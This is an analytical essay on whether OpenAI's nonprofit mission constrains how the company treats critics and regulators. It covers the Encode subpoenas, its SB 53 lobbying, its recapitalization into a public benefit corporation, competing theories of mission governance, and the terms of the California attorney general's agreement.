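# Do nonprofit missions constrain how AI developers treat critics and regulators?

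## The question and the organisations involved

A charity controls OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The charity's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit with three employees, wrote that OpenAI had served him and Encode with legal demands for documents while they were campaigning for a California AI safety law. He asked whether anyone believed such actions were "consistent with OpenAI's nonprofit mission" (Goldman, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, 2025). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that such demands are a standard part of litigation. Encode had taken Elon Musk's side in his lawsuit against OpenAI, and OpenAI wanted to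 know whether a competitor was backing it.

Calvin's question, put generally, is whether a public mission written into an AI developer's founding documents changes how the developer treats its critics and regulators. Answering it requires some terms from charity and company law, because OpenAI's mission binds different parts of OpenAI in different ways.

### Charities, companies and the duties of directors

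A charity exists for a public purpose and has no owners. It may make money, but it must spend that money on its purpose and may not pay out profits to the people who run or fund it. The beneficiaries usually cannot enforce the purpose themselves, especially when they are all of humanity. In the United States, that job falls mainly to the attorney general, a state's chief legal officer. Not For Private Gain's *AN OPEN LETTER*, by a coalition opposed to OpenAI's restructuring, urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to use this power to protect OpenAI's charitable purpose on the public's behalf.

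A charity can control a for-profit subsidiary. The subsidiary can sell shares and pay investors a return, which the charity cannot do, while the charity keeps the power to choose who runs the subsidiary.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' money, the interests of people the business affects, and a public purpose stated in the company's charter. Delaware introduced the form in 2013, and O'Brien and Beaty (2025), in *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*, mention Amalgamated Bank and the education platform Coursera among the companies that use it. The duty to balance is fairly weak. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), directors must weigh the public purpose but need not put it first, and only shareholders have recourse if directors grossly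 disregard it.

Directors of any of these bodies owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with loyalty and care for the organisation and its purpose. A charity's director owes loyalty to the mission, while a PBC's director has to weigh the mission against investors' returns. Most of OpenAI's directors hold both roles. OpenAI's *Our structure* states that every director of the charity except the computer scientist Zico Kolter also joined the company's board when the present structure took effect.

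### How OpenAI's structure changed

OpenAI has altered the relation between its charity and its business several times:

- 2015: Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit research lab that would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It lived on donations, including $137 million in cash, by the account that OpenAI (2024) gives of its own history.
- 2019: OpenAI estimated that building AGI would take around $10 billion, far more than donors would give. It created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and capped the profit that investors and employees could take from it. Anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit.
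- December 2024: The board announced a plan to turn the subsidiary into a PBC that would run the business by itself. The nonprofit would hold shares in it and do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. OpenAI's reason was that investors, at the scale it now needed, wanted ordinary shares.
- May 2025: OpenAI (2025) dropped the central part of that plan, after talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general, and said the nonprofit would stay in control. The cap on profits would still go.
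- October 2025: OpenAI completed its recapitalization. The subsidiary became a PBC, OpenAI Group PBC (the OpenAI PBC from here on), with the same mission as the charity. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation, with a stake worth about $130 billion, as Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announced for the board.
- 2026: OpenAI began preparing to list its shares on the stock market.

The Foundation held 26% of the OpenAI PBC, slightly less than Microsoft. Its control comes from special voting rights rather than from this stake. Only the Foundation holds these rights, which let it appoint all of the company's directors and replace them at any time. New investors could therefore reduce the Foundation's share without affecting its power to appoint directors.

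OpenAI calls this arrangement the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry. Not For Private Gain, a coalition whose signatories include Calvin, considers it a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan but a significant downgrade from the earlier structure, in which the nonprofit managed the whole business. The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. The coalition thinks this gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when caution might be better for the public.

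OpenAI had not listed by early December 2026. It announced on 8 June that it had filed confidential paperwork with the US securities regulator, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). In September Altman, the chief executive, ruled out listing in 2026. In November Greg Brockman, the company's president, said it would be ready to list in 2027, as Kitson reported in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026). On 3 December Brockman sent staff a memo that made "time-discounted revenue" (sales, with earlier income counting for more than later income) the company's "north star" and told them to weigh a project's effect on revenue before starting it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*, adds that revenue was then running at about $50 billion a year, nearly 20% below target. Brockman also wrote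 that staff should accept the pressures of running a disciplined business but resist those "which get in the way of the ...", as Faisal (2026) quotes from Bloomberg's report in *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*.

### Anthropic

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is the closest comparison to OpenAI. Seven former OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded it because they wanted a company that more clearly put safety first. It is a PBC like OpenAI's business, but no charity controls it. Instead, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects a majority of its directors. Anthropic went public before OpenAI, on 19 November 2026. The listing raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and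 the company ended the day with a market value of $1.75 trillion. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, writes that the company still pledges to prioritise humanity's benefit and now faces shareholders who want profits. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said on the day of the listing that the pull between safety and AI progress was one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company".

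### Conduct toward critics and regulators

The conduct in question takes four main forms: lawsuits and subpoenas, lobbying and political spending, compliance and disclosure, and the treatment of staff who dissent. Calvin's complaint touches on all four.

The sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's door with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony that a party to a lawsuit can also serve on people outside the case. OpenAI asked for documents including Calvin's communications about SB 53, the California bill that Encode was supporting. SB 53 became law in September 2025 and requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state.

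While legislators were still negotiating SB 53, OpenAI wrote to the governor's office proposing that California treat a company as compliant if it had already signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the EU's AI Code of Practice. Calvin regards this as an attempt to gut the bill. Kwon says that OpenAI never opposed it and only commented on how to fit it with other standards. *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints Kwon's posts and the subpoena's full list of requests in a commentary hostile to OpenAI.

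Compliance and disclosure cover whether a developer bound by a rule or its own promise publishes what it must, on time and in usable detail, and whether it lets outsiders check. Kwon defended OpenAI's record here, writing that it signed the EU code early and is one of the few labs that submit models to the American and British government testing institutes.

Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the subpoenas, at what he called "possibly a risk to my whole career". He appealed to the mission, writing that OpenAI has a duty to all of humanity and must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Kwon wrote that OpenAI has told employees they are free to voice their views on regulation even when they disagree with the company. In such cases, only the company's later treatment of these employees, in their contracts, pay and careers, counts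 as its conduct.

The question is whether OpenAI's mission changes how it sues, lobbies and argues with its employees. The fact that it does these things is little evidence either way, because any large company does them, and most of this is lawful.

### What "constrain" has to mean

A mission constrains a company when it leads the company to give up something it would otherwise have kept, such as money, time, a legal advantage or influence over a law. This includes choosing not to act, for instance when a company's lawyers decide against a subpoena that would have helped their case.

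The definition requires a developer to give something up because a mission as broad as OpenAI's is compatible with almost anything a growing company would want to do. In a May 2025 letter to employees, Altman described the wide use of ChatGPT as one of the most direct fulfilments of the mission he could imagine, and said that serving everyone might eventually take trillions of dollars. On that reading, raising capital and selling more of the product both advance the mission, but a company with no mission would do the same. The wording also gives a board little basis for objecting. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar quoted by Fortune (2026), observes that neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions safety, and expects that it "will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it".

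It is harder to establish the other half of the definition, that the company would have acted differently without the mission. OpenAI's delayed listing is an example. Altman said in September 2026 that it would be ill-advised to go public "given everything happening with safety" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in cash that year, so putting off a share sale looks like a sacrifice. But *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) had reported in June that the company was weighing the same delay while Altman held out for a valuation of $1 trillion. A company that cared only about money might well have waited too. Perhaps both motives were at work, and the delay alone is not enough to distinguish them.

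The reversal of May 2025 is a better candidate for a case where the mission made a difference. Altman conceded that raising money would "maybe be easier" for a "fully normal company", so OpenAI gave something up by keeping the nonprofit in control. But two attorneys general were reviewing the plan, and they had a say over it only because OpenAI was a charity. The mission mattered in that case with public officials backing it. It does not follow that it matters where no official is watching, which may be true of much of the conduct Calvin complained about. Not For Private Gain says it is regrettable that the rule requiring the OpenAI PBC's directors to consider only the mission applies to safety and security decisions but does not explicitly extend to lobbying.

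Constraint from inside the company is even harder to observe. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control illusory because there was "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit". The nonprofit board's short-lived removal of Altman in 2023 is at least arguably an exception. The lack of evidence is also weaker support for Weissman's claim than it seems, because a board that never overrules its managers may be a rubber stamp, or its managers may drop proposals they know it would refuse, and outsiders can't tell which. Nearly the same people sit on both boards, so an open clash between the charity and the company is unlikely in any case. Still, the burden of proof lies with those who say the mission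 constrains the company, because outsiders have no reason to rely on a constraint that never leads it to make a visible sacrifice.

There is no version of OpenAI without a controlling charity to compare it with, so the evidence has to be indirect. Governing documents establish what directors owe to the mission and who can hold them to it, and the enforcement record shows whether anyone has. For particular episodes, emails and testimony that come out in court are better evidence than public statements, because people produced them under different pressures. Anthropic and the developers with no comparable mission provide a rough control group, but it is very small and its members differ in their founders, investors and opponents. Studies of other industries cover far more organisations. Some experiments randomly assign people to a mission or to none, which comes closest to the comparison the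 definition calls for, but the subjects are not AI developers. Which result to expect is disputed, because economists, lawyers and psychologists have given reasons why a mission should restrain an organisation and reasons why it might free one to behave worse.

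## Theories of why a mission would or would not bind

Writers on OpenAI and Anthropic give roughly four answers to whether a mission binds a company. The companies say that legal duties, control and staff who joined for the mission make it binding. Many critics think profit prevails whatever the governing documents require. Scholars of nonprofit law think the answer depends on whether independent people hold powers they can enforce. A mission may also make a company harsher toward critics and regulators, because people who believe their success serves humanity may come to see opponents as obstacles.

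### Hansmann's theory of nonprofits

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann based his theory, set out in the 1980 article *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*, on the fact that people sometimes can't judge what they have paid for. Someone who gives money to feed people in a distant country won't be there to see whether the food arrives. A business taking that money could deliver less than it promised, and its owners could keep the difference. A nonprofit may not distribute profits to the people who control it, a rule Hansmann called the nondistribution constraint, so they gain much less from cheating. His argument holds even if charity managers are no better people than business managers.

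The theory seems to fit AI safety well. The public can't see how carefully a developer tested a model, and regulators often have to rely on what the developer discloses. If the people in charge couldn't profit from skimping on safety, they would have less reason to do so or to mislead officials about it. They might still want high salaries, prestige or a larger organisation, so the constraint is incomplete even in an ordinary charity.

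This argument weakens much more once the charity owns a business with outside investors. The bar on distributing profits still applies to the OpenAI Foundation, but not to the OpenAI PBC, the company whose conduct is in question, so the PBC's investors and staff can keep what they make.

OpenAI's 2019 profit cap was a partial fix, but it was very high. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, puts it at up to a hundred times the investment, which would have let Microsoft take $1.3 trillion on the $13 billion it put in. The later recapitalization removed the cap.

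That leaves control by a charity's board. Hansmann and the economist Steen Thomsen later studied foundation-owned companies, which are more common in Europe. According to the Harvard chapter's summary of this research, such companies do fairly well financially, and foundation ownership may restrain short-term profit motives. It seems to work better when the foundation's directors keep some distance from the company's managers but still think of themselves as the company's owners. OpenAI's directors have little such distance, since nearly all of them sit on both boards. Critics cited in The Chronicle of Philanthropy contrast this with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the Danish drugmaker and has a fully independent board. Hansmann's theory therefore gives a decent reason to trust how the OpenAI Foundation spends its money, but a much weaker one to trust how the company treats a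 critic or a bill.

### What a law could cost the Foundation

Ownership also gives the charity a financial interest in OpenAI's value. At the end of 2025 the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity, plus rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, and it had given about $41 million in grants that year. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes these figures from a New York Times report on a tax filing the paper obtained. If a state safety law lowered the company's value by 1%, the Foundation's equity would fall by about $1.4 billion, some 34 times what it gave away in 2025.

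That multiple overstates the conflict somewhat. It compares a one-off loss of capital with a single year's giving, and 2025 was an unusual year, which the Foundation began with only about $14 million. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). It may be fairer to ask how much the loss would reduce the Foundation's giving each year. Private foundations must pay out 5% of their assets annually. The OpenAI Foundation is exempt because it is legally a public charity, but if it followed the same rule, a $1.4 billion loss would reduce its grants by about $70 million a year, which is still more than it gave in all of 2025.

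The Foundation's directors owe their duty to the mission, and the endowment is only a means to it. In principle, if the law makes advanced AI safer for humanity, they should want it even if it costs the Foundation $1.4 billion, and a director who opposed it merely to protect the share price would be failing in that duty. But the mission is so broad that a director could oppose the law out of a sincere belief that $1.4 billion spent on curing diseases would do humanity more good. Outsiders could hardly show that this belief was wrong, or that the Foundation's wealth had influenced it.

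The conflict predates the recapitalization. Under the old cap, the nonprofit stood to receive everything above the limit, so it too could gain from enormous profits. Now the Foundation gains or loses with every change in the company's value, as other shareholders do.

### The case that the mission binds

In 2019 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's founders, wrote that all investors and employees signed agreements prioritizing the company's obligation to its statement of principles, the OpenAI Charter, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". *Board Control of a Charity’s Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) reproduces this promise and the warning on OpenAI's investment paperwork that the partnership might never make a profit.

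A mission may bind a company through both law and its staff. Directors who owe a duty to the mission have a reason to refuse profitable plans that would harm it. Investors who dislike the refusal can't replace them, because only the charity can appoint directors. Staff who joined for the mission may also object or leave when the company departs from it, and they are hard to replace when skilled researchers are scarce. Joshua Achiam's public criticism of the subpoenas is an example of this pressure.

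OpenAI repeated the argument about control in May 2025, when it told California's attorney general that the nonprofit would "remain in control of the OpenAI enterprise" (OpenAI, 2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, wanted the safety mission to take priority over the company's financial interests (Delaware News, 2025). Anthropic seeks a similar result without a charity. It says that it and its Long-Term Benefit Trust share the purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors elected by the trustees have less to fear from shareholders who want quicker profits.

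Some evidence supports this view. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked to delay a model's release and had met no pushback. Delaying a product usually costs money, so this looks like a real constraint. But his testimony leaves open when this happened, why, and how much it cost.

The argument also concerns model releases, where the committee has an explicit power. Extending it to critics depends on a reading of the mission that is sensible but that the wording doesn't require. On that reading, a developer that wants AI to benefit everyone has reason to welcome people who find its mistakes, and would damage its own mission by intimidating them.

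### The case that profit prevails

In January 2025 OpenAI joined Stargate, a very large data-centre venture. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Markup (2025) that this was further evidence for his view that the nonprofit had no real control. A petition to California's attorney general, *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*, asked the state to move OpenAI's charitable assets to one or more separate nonprofits with a genuinely independent board. The petitioners evidently thought a mission could still matter under a different board, and were more pessimistic about OpenAI's board than about missions in general.

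In 2017, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales made a more general argument, that public companies tend to shed their social commitments over time. They called this amoral drift. Suppose a company gives up some profit to avoid polluting, and a bidder who plans to pollute and earn more offers shareholders a premium for their shares. One shareholder would give up $1,000 to prevent the pollution. But if this shareholder's decision has only a one-in-a-million chance of settling the outcome, refusing the offer is worth a tenth of a cent, less than almost any premium. The other shareholders reason the same way, and the bid succeeds. Directors who foresee this will pollute first to keep control. Many directors also believe, mistakenly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value.

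The remedies Hart and Zingales suggest all take power from shareholders, for instance through commitments in the charter, shares with unequal votes, or a board like a charitable foundation's. OpenAI and Anthropic adopted versions of these. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that they guard against the wrong group, because the greater danger comes from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers whom the company pays partly in shares and can't do without. Employees on a plain salary tend to prefer a stable, cautious employer, but those with shares could gain a fortune if a risky plan succeeds. Unlike small shareholders, employees can also seriously harm the company by leaving, especially in a group.

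When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, the company's employees had a lot of money at stake. A share sale was planned, and in February 2024 it valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Employees threatened to leave en masse, and Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI with capital and computing power, offered them jobs. Under this pressure, the board reinstated Altman.

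The chapter acknowledges that its explanation is speculative. Perhaps many employees thought Altman served the mission better than the board did. Aprill and colleagues remark that the employees' protest would have meant more if they hadn't stood to profit from the company's valuation. That's fair, but having a financial motive doesn't prove that it was why they protested.

Investors have influence over OpenAI whether or not they can vote, because the company keeps needing money. In early February 2026 it was in talks with SoftBank for another $30 billion, and a company raising sums like that has to keep investors willing to fund it. The Fletcher School at Tufts University published an analysis claiming that the Foundation, with 26% of the shares, had in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control, but holding 26% of the shares is not the same as holding 26% of the votes.

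The Harvard chapter considers tying employees' shares to safety goals, but safety is hard to measure, and the shares would typically vest after three years, perhaps long before the worst harms appeared. It concludes that people who take the dangers seriously shouldn't leave them to companies' private arrangements. If so, the main safeguard is regulation, which companies have a financial reason to weaken. Profit may usually prevail, but the theory's claim that it does so "whatever the documents say" is too strong, because it doesn't easily explain cases like Kolter's delays or OpenAI's decision to keep the nonprofit in control.

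### The case for independent people with enforceable powers

Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, who study nonprofit law, traced how the charity in OpenAI's original structure controlled each of the companies below it, and concluded that OpenAI had taken unusual care to protect its purpose. But they wrote that "even the most carefully thought-out structures are for naught" unless directors fulfil their duties.

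On this view, directors need to be independent so that they don't profit from the decisions they are supposed to check, and someone outside needs the power to act when they fail. In 2023, most of the directors who removed Altman were independent and had no stake in the business, and the board had the authority to dismiss him, but they still lost. Aprill and colleagues suspect that Altman had gathered so much power in the company and in Silicon Valley that the board was no longer in charge.

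Outsiders seem unlikely to hold a nonprofit to its mission. State attorneys general can enforce a charity's purpose but have depleted budgets. Dismissed directors may not want another fight, and it is unclear who else would have standing to sue. The federal tax authorities mostly want to know that a charity has some valid charitable purpose, and care less whether it is the original one.

According to Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, OpenAI's current arrangements do poorly by this standard. In September 2026 the coalition found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation had staff to oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified that the nonprofit was "not a research organization" but a "grantmaking organization", and that the company "ensures safety". Taylor was answering a question about safety researchers,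 so his remark may be weaker evidence than the coalition suggests. Two directors who joined both boards in July also ran companies that were significant OpenAI customers. The Foundation has since announced that Paul Christiano, a well-known AI alignment researcher, is joining its board. His expertise should help the board question the company's safety decisions.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that people who guard a mission without answering to investors may do too much as well as too little. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. For about twenty years the two sides settled their disputes in private. In 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew their Israeli licensee's contract.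 Boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by several American states followed. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and let the licensee sell the ice cream in Israel permanently.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in Altman's dismissal. The board nearly destroyed the investors' holdings, then lost its seats, and some of the most safety-minded researchers later left to start competing companies. They prefer Anthropic's design, in which a large enough majority of stockholders can abolish the Long-Term Benefit Trust and remove the directors it chose. They call this power a "kill switch" and expect it to deter the trustees from drastic action.

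Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI are the only companies that Fried and Reiter count as having fully insulated guardians, but two failures are little evidence for a theory. During two decades of private settlements at Ben & Jerry's, the directors may sometimes have quietly got their way, and no one knows whether OpenAI became less safe after 2023. Still, letting investors dismiss trustees involves a trade-off, because it makes the trustees less likely to provoke a disaster but also less likely to insist on a large sacrifice.

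### The case that a mission hardens conduct

A mission may lead a company to treat critics and regulators worse, though nobody seems to have worked this view out as a theory of AI companies. A company that loses a fight over a bill usually loses money. Managers who believe that their success will decide whether AGI benefits humanity think far more is at stake, so they may fight harder and excuse worse conduct. They may also find it hard to believe that an opponent means well. Psychologists study a related effect, moral licensing, in which people who have done or professed good feel freer to behave badly afterwards.

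OpenAI has sometimes described its conflicts in these terms. In its May 2025 letter, it accused Elon Musk of a "campaign of harassment and misinformation" and said it was working more with nonprofits to further its mission "in the face of such detractors". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Jason Kwon asked the two states' attorneys general to investigate Musk. Kwon said Musk had tried to seize control of the nonprofit "for his personal gain".

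These letters are weak evidence. Musk owned a rival AI company, was suing OpenAI and had led a $97.4 billion bid for it, so a company with no mission would probably have hit back too. Talking to more nonprofits is also a mild response. The letters do show how easily OpenAI can describe an attack on the company as an attack on the charity.

The hardening view depends on people at OpenAI equating the company's success with the mission. The Charter gives them a reason not to, because it commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. Anyone who takes that promise seriously can't regard a rival as a threat to humanity merely for being ahead. However, *Not For Private Gain* observes that OpenAI at times describes its mission as building AGI, when the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity whoever builds it. The hardening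 view is more plausible the more OpenAI's leaders think of the mission as building AGI.

### What each view predicts

| View | Subpoenas | Lobbying | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mission binds | OpenAI passes up some lawful demands that would help its case, particularly against small nonprofits | It accepts useful rules even when they cost it money or time | It protects staff who object and sometimes changes course |
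| Profit prevails | It serves them whenever the likely benefit exceeds the legal fees and bad publicity | It resists costly rules, much as developers without a mission do | It tolerates objections until they threaten revenue, and shares give staff a reason to keep quiet |
| Independent enforcement decides | It shows little restraint unless independent directors or a court can step in | It shows restraint over model releases, where the committee has power, but little over legislation | Objections matter when staff can take them to someone with the power to act |
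| The mission hardens conduct | It asks for more than the case needs and suspects critics of working for rivals | It fights rules as threats to the mission, even when compliance would be cheap | It treats objections as disloyalty to the cause |

An aggressive subpoena fits both the profit view and the hardening view. But a company that cares only about money should drop a demand once the bad publicity would lose it more money than the documents are worth, while one that believes it is defending humanity may carry on. Support for a safety law is evidence that the mission binds only when the company had something substantial to lose, because a company seeking only profit might also support a law that affects it little or burdens its rivals more. The view that independent enforcement determines whether a mission binds makes the most specific prediction, which is that OpenAI will behave better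 in exactly those areas where somebody outside management can stop it.

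## What OpenAI's governing documents require

OpenAI's directors must put the mission ahead of profit in decisions about safety and security. In other decisions, including those about lawsuits and lobbying, the directors of the OpenAI PBC may weigh the mission against investors' returns. The only limit on lobbying in the governing documents applies to the charity, not the company.

Five documents are relevant. The Foundation's certificate of incorporation states the mission, and the OpenAI Charter, published in 2018, sets out principles for pursuing it. The OpenAI PBC has its own certificate. The other two are the California agreement, which the California Attorney General's Office (2025) has published in full, and the statement of no objection that Delaware's attorney general issued a day later. OpenAI accepted the conditions in both so that the two attorneys general would let the recapitalization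 go ahead.

### The mission in the Foundation's certificate

Under Delaware law, a certificate of incorporation creates a corporation, and the directors have no authority to violate the certificate. OpenAI's founders filed the charity's certificate in December 2015, and the charity included a copy in the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) it sent to California's attorney general. The charity's specific purpose was originally to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology that "will benefit the public". It could not exist for anyone's private gain, and its property was permanently dedicated to its charitable purposes. OpenAI amended the certificate on 23 April 2020, according to Not For Private Gain (2025). The purpose is now "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

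Under the 2015 certificate, "no substantial part" of the charity's activities may consist of attempts to influence legislation, and the charity must stay out of candidates' campaigns altogether. Federal tax law puts the same limits on every charity of this type. They don't apply to the OpenAI PBC, a separate, taxable company that can lobby as much as any other business. The lobbying limit restricts only how much the charity lobbies, so a small campaign against a good law would be allowed.

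Charities also describe their mission every year on a federal tax form, and OpenAI has changed its description six times in nine years, by Fortune's count. For a time the form described AI that "safely" benefits humanity, but a later filing dropped that word and used the certificate's wording instead. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar quoted in Fortune, takes this as a signal that OpenAI now ranks profits above the safety of its products. *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published in October 2026, treats it as the removal of safety from the mission.

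The change to the tax form's description of the mission probably had no legal effect, because the certificate of incorporation sets the mission and the tax form only reports it. The certificate had used its present wording since 2020, so the new description is closer to the legal text than the old one was. Paragraph 3 of the California agreement then fixed the Foundation's mission as the one "currently codified in its Certificate of Incorporation" and required the OpenAI PBC to adopt the same one. In the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, still describes the mission as including "the safe development and distribution of such technology". The edited tax form may be evidence of OpenAI's priorities, but a director could not cite it as permission to ignore safety.

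OpenAI did lose a legally important commitment to safety, but it was in different documents, the agreements that governed its for-profit companies under the old structure. These put the mission first in everything. One of them, the *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), opens with a notice to investors that defines the mission as ensuring that "safe artificial general intelligence is developed and benefits all of humanity". The notice warns that the company's duty to the mission and the Charter takes precedence over any obligation to make a profit, and it makes no exception for lawsuits or lobbying. The recapitalization replaced this general priority with one that covers only safety and security.

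### The Charter's promise to cooperate

The Charter comes closest to a rule about how OpenAI should treat outsiders. In it, OpenAI promises to "actively cooperate with other research and policy institutions" and to help create a global community that works together on AGI's problems. OpenAI also says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promises to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders.

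OpenAI's promise to cooperate with policy institutions doesn't specify which ones, or how. The sentences around it are about publishing research and sharing work on safety, policy and standards, which OpenAI could do with dozens of institutions while fighting one of them in court. A critic could still reasonably argue that an AI policy nonprofit is a policy institution, and that serving it with a sweeping demand for documents is the opposite of cooperation.

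OpenAI can also use the Charter to argue against regulation. The Charter states that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to address AGI's impact on society effectively, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". If that is true, a law that slows OpenAI down could harm the mission, at least if it slows rivals less.

The Charter's legal force is limited. Paragraph 4 of the California agreement requires the OpenAI PBC to publish it and calls its contents the principles that the company "will use to execute the Mission". A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called this requirement one of the key concessions. Not For Private Gain also welcomed it, but pointed out that the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project and assist it would bind the company only if it were in the PBC's certificate, which it isn't. The same must be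 true of the Charter's promise to cooperate. OpenAI would plainly break the agreement if it took the Charter off its website, but a breach would be much harder to show if it treated a think tank badly.

OpenAI also seems to rely on other principles in its policy work. In its June 2026 public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) named five principles that shape how it engages in public policy, starting with "democratization". They come from *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) and are not the Charter's four. Neither attorney general mentioned them in their conditions, so OpenAI can presumably rewrite them at any time.

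### What the OpenAI PBC's directors owe

Section 362 of Delaware's corporation law requires every PBC to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people it affects, and the public benefit. Section 365 places that duty on the board. The law does not assign weights to the three, and Ebrahim (2026) notes that the board decides how to weigh them.

Section 365 also limits challenges to directors' decisions. Directors meet their duty if their decision is informed, if they have no personal stake in it, and if it isn't so unreasonable that no person of sound judgment would approve it. They also owe no duty to members of the public merely because the company's purpose is to benefit them. So although OpenAI's purpose is to benefit everyone, almost nobody outside the company has legal grounds to complain that the board balanced competing interests badly.

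In May 2025, OpenAI described a public benefit corporation (PBC) as a company that "has to consider the interests of both shareholders and the mission". Not For Private Gain had objected that a PBC's directors would no longer have a primary duty to the mission unless its certificate of incorporation imposed one. OpenAI's certificate imposes that duty only for safety and security.

Delaware approved the PBC's certificate on 28 October 2025. Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* lists 17,870,000,001 authorised shares of common stock. The single share above the round number may well be the control share, since *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy and Aguilar, 2026) describes nonprofit control as resting on one special share of Class N stock. The Foundation could therefore sell its whole 26% stake and still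 choose the company's directors. Under paragraph 2 of the California agreement, only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the control shares.

Only the Foundation can appoint directors, but stockholders can also remove them. According to Not For Private Gain's reading of the certificate, this takes a two-thirds vote of the stockholders, and stockholders other than the Foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The coalition worries that investors could use this power against directors they think care too much about the mission.

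The risk that investors will remove a director seems small for now. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the holders of about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to vote for it. They couldn't succeed without Microsoft, which held about 27% when the recapitalization closed, and the Foundation would still choose the replacement. A director who annoyed investors by objecting to a lobbying campaign would therefore be fairly secure as long as the Foundation wanted to keep them.

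### The California agreement, paragraph by paragraph

In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta said the agreement's main gains were that OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritise safety and stay in California.

Paragraph 5 requires the Foundation's directors to "act in support and furtherance of the Mission" with loyalty and care. This duty has no exception for profit and isn't limited to safety. It applies whenever they act for the Foundation, including when they decide whether to keep or replace a director of the OpenAI PBC. In principle, a Foundation director who thought the company was bullying its critics, and that this harmed the mission, would have to consider removing the people responsible.

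Under paragraph 7, the company needs the Foundation's written approval for six kinds of action:

- amending its corporate governance guidelines
- changing the mission in its certificate
- selling the company or its material assets
- issuing more control shares
- creating other stock that can vote on directors, with some exceptions
- changing its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of the control shares

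These approvals protect OpenAI's corporate structure. They let the Foundation veto a merger, but they don't cover lawsuits, political donations or letters to governors.

Under paragraph 8, the PBC's certificate must require its board to consider only the mission "in respect of safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise". On such issues, directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law permits this by allowing a certificate to modify the board's usual authority to run the company. The rule is stronger than the ordinary balancing of interests or an instruction to give the mission extra weight, because directors aren't supposed to weigh money at all.

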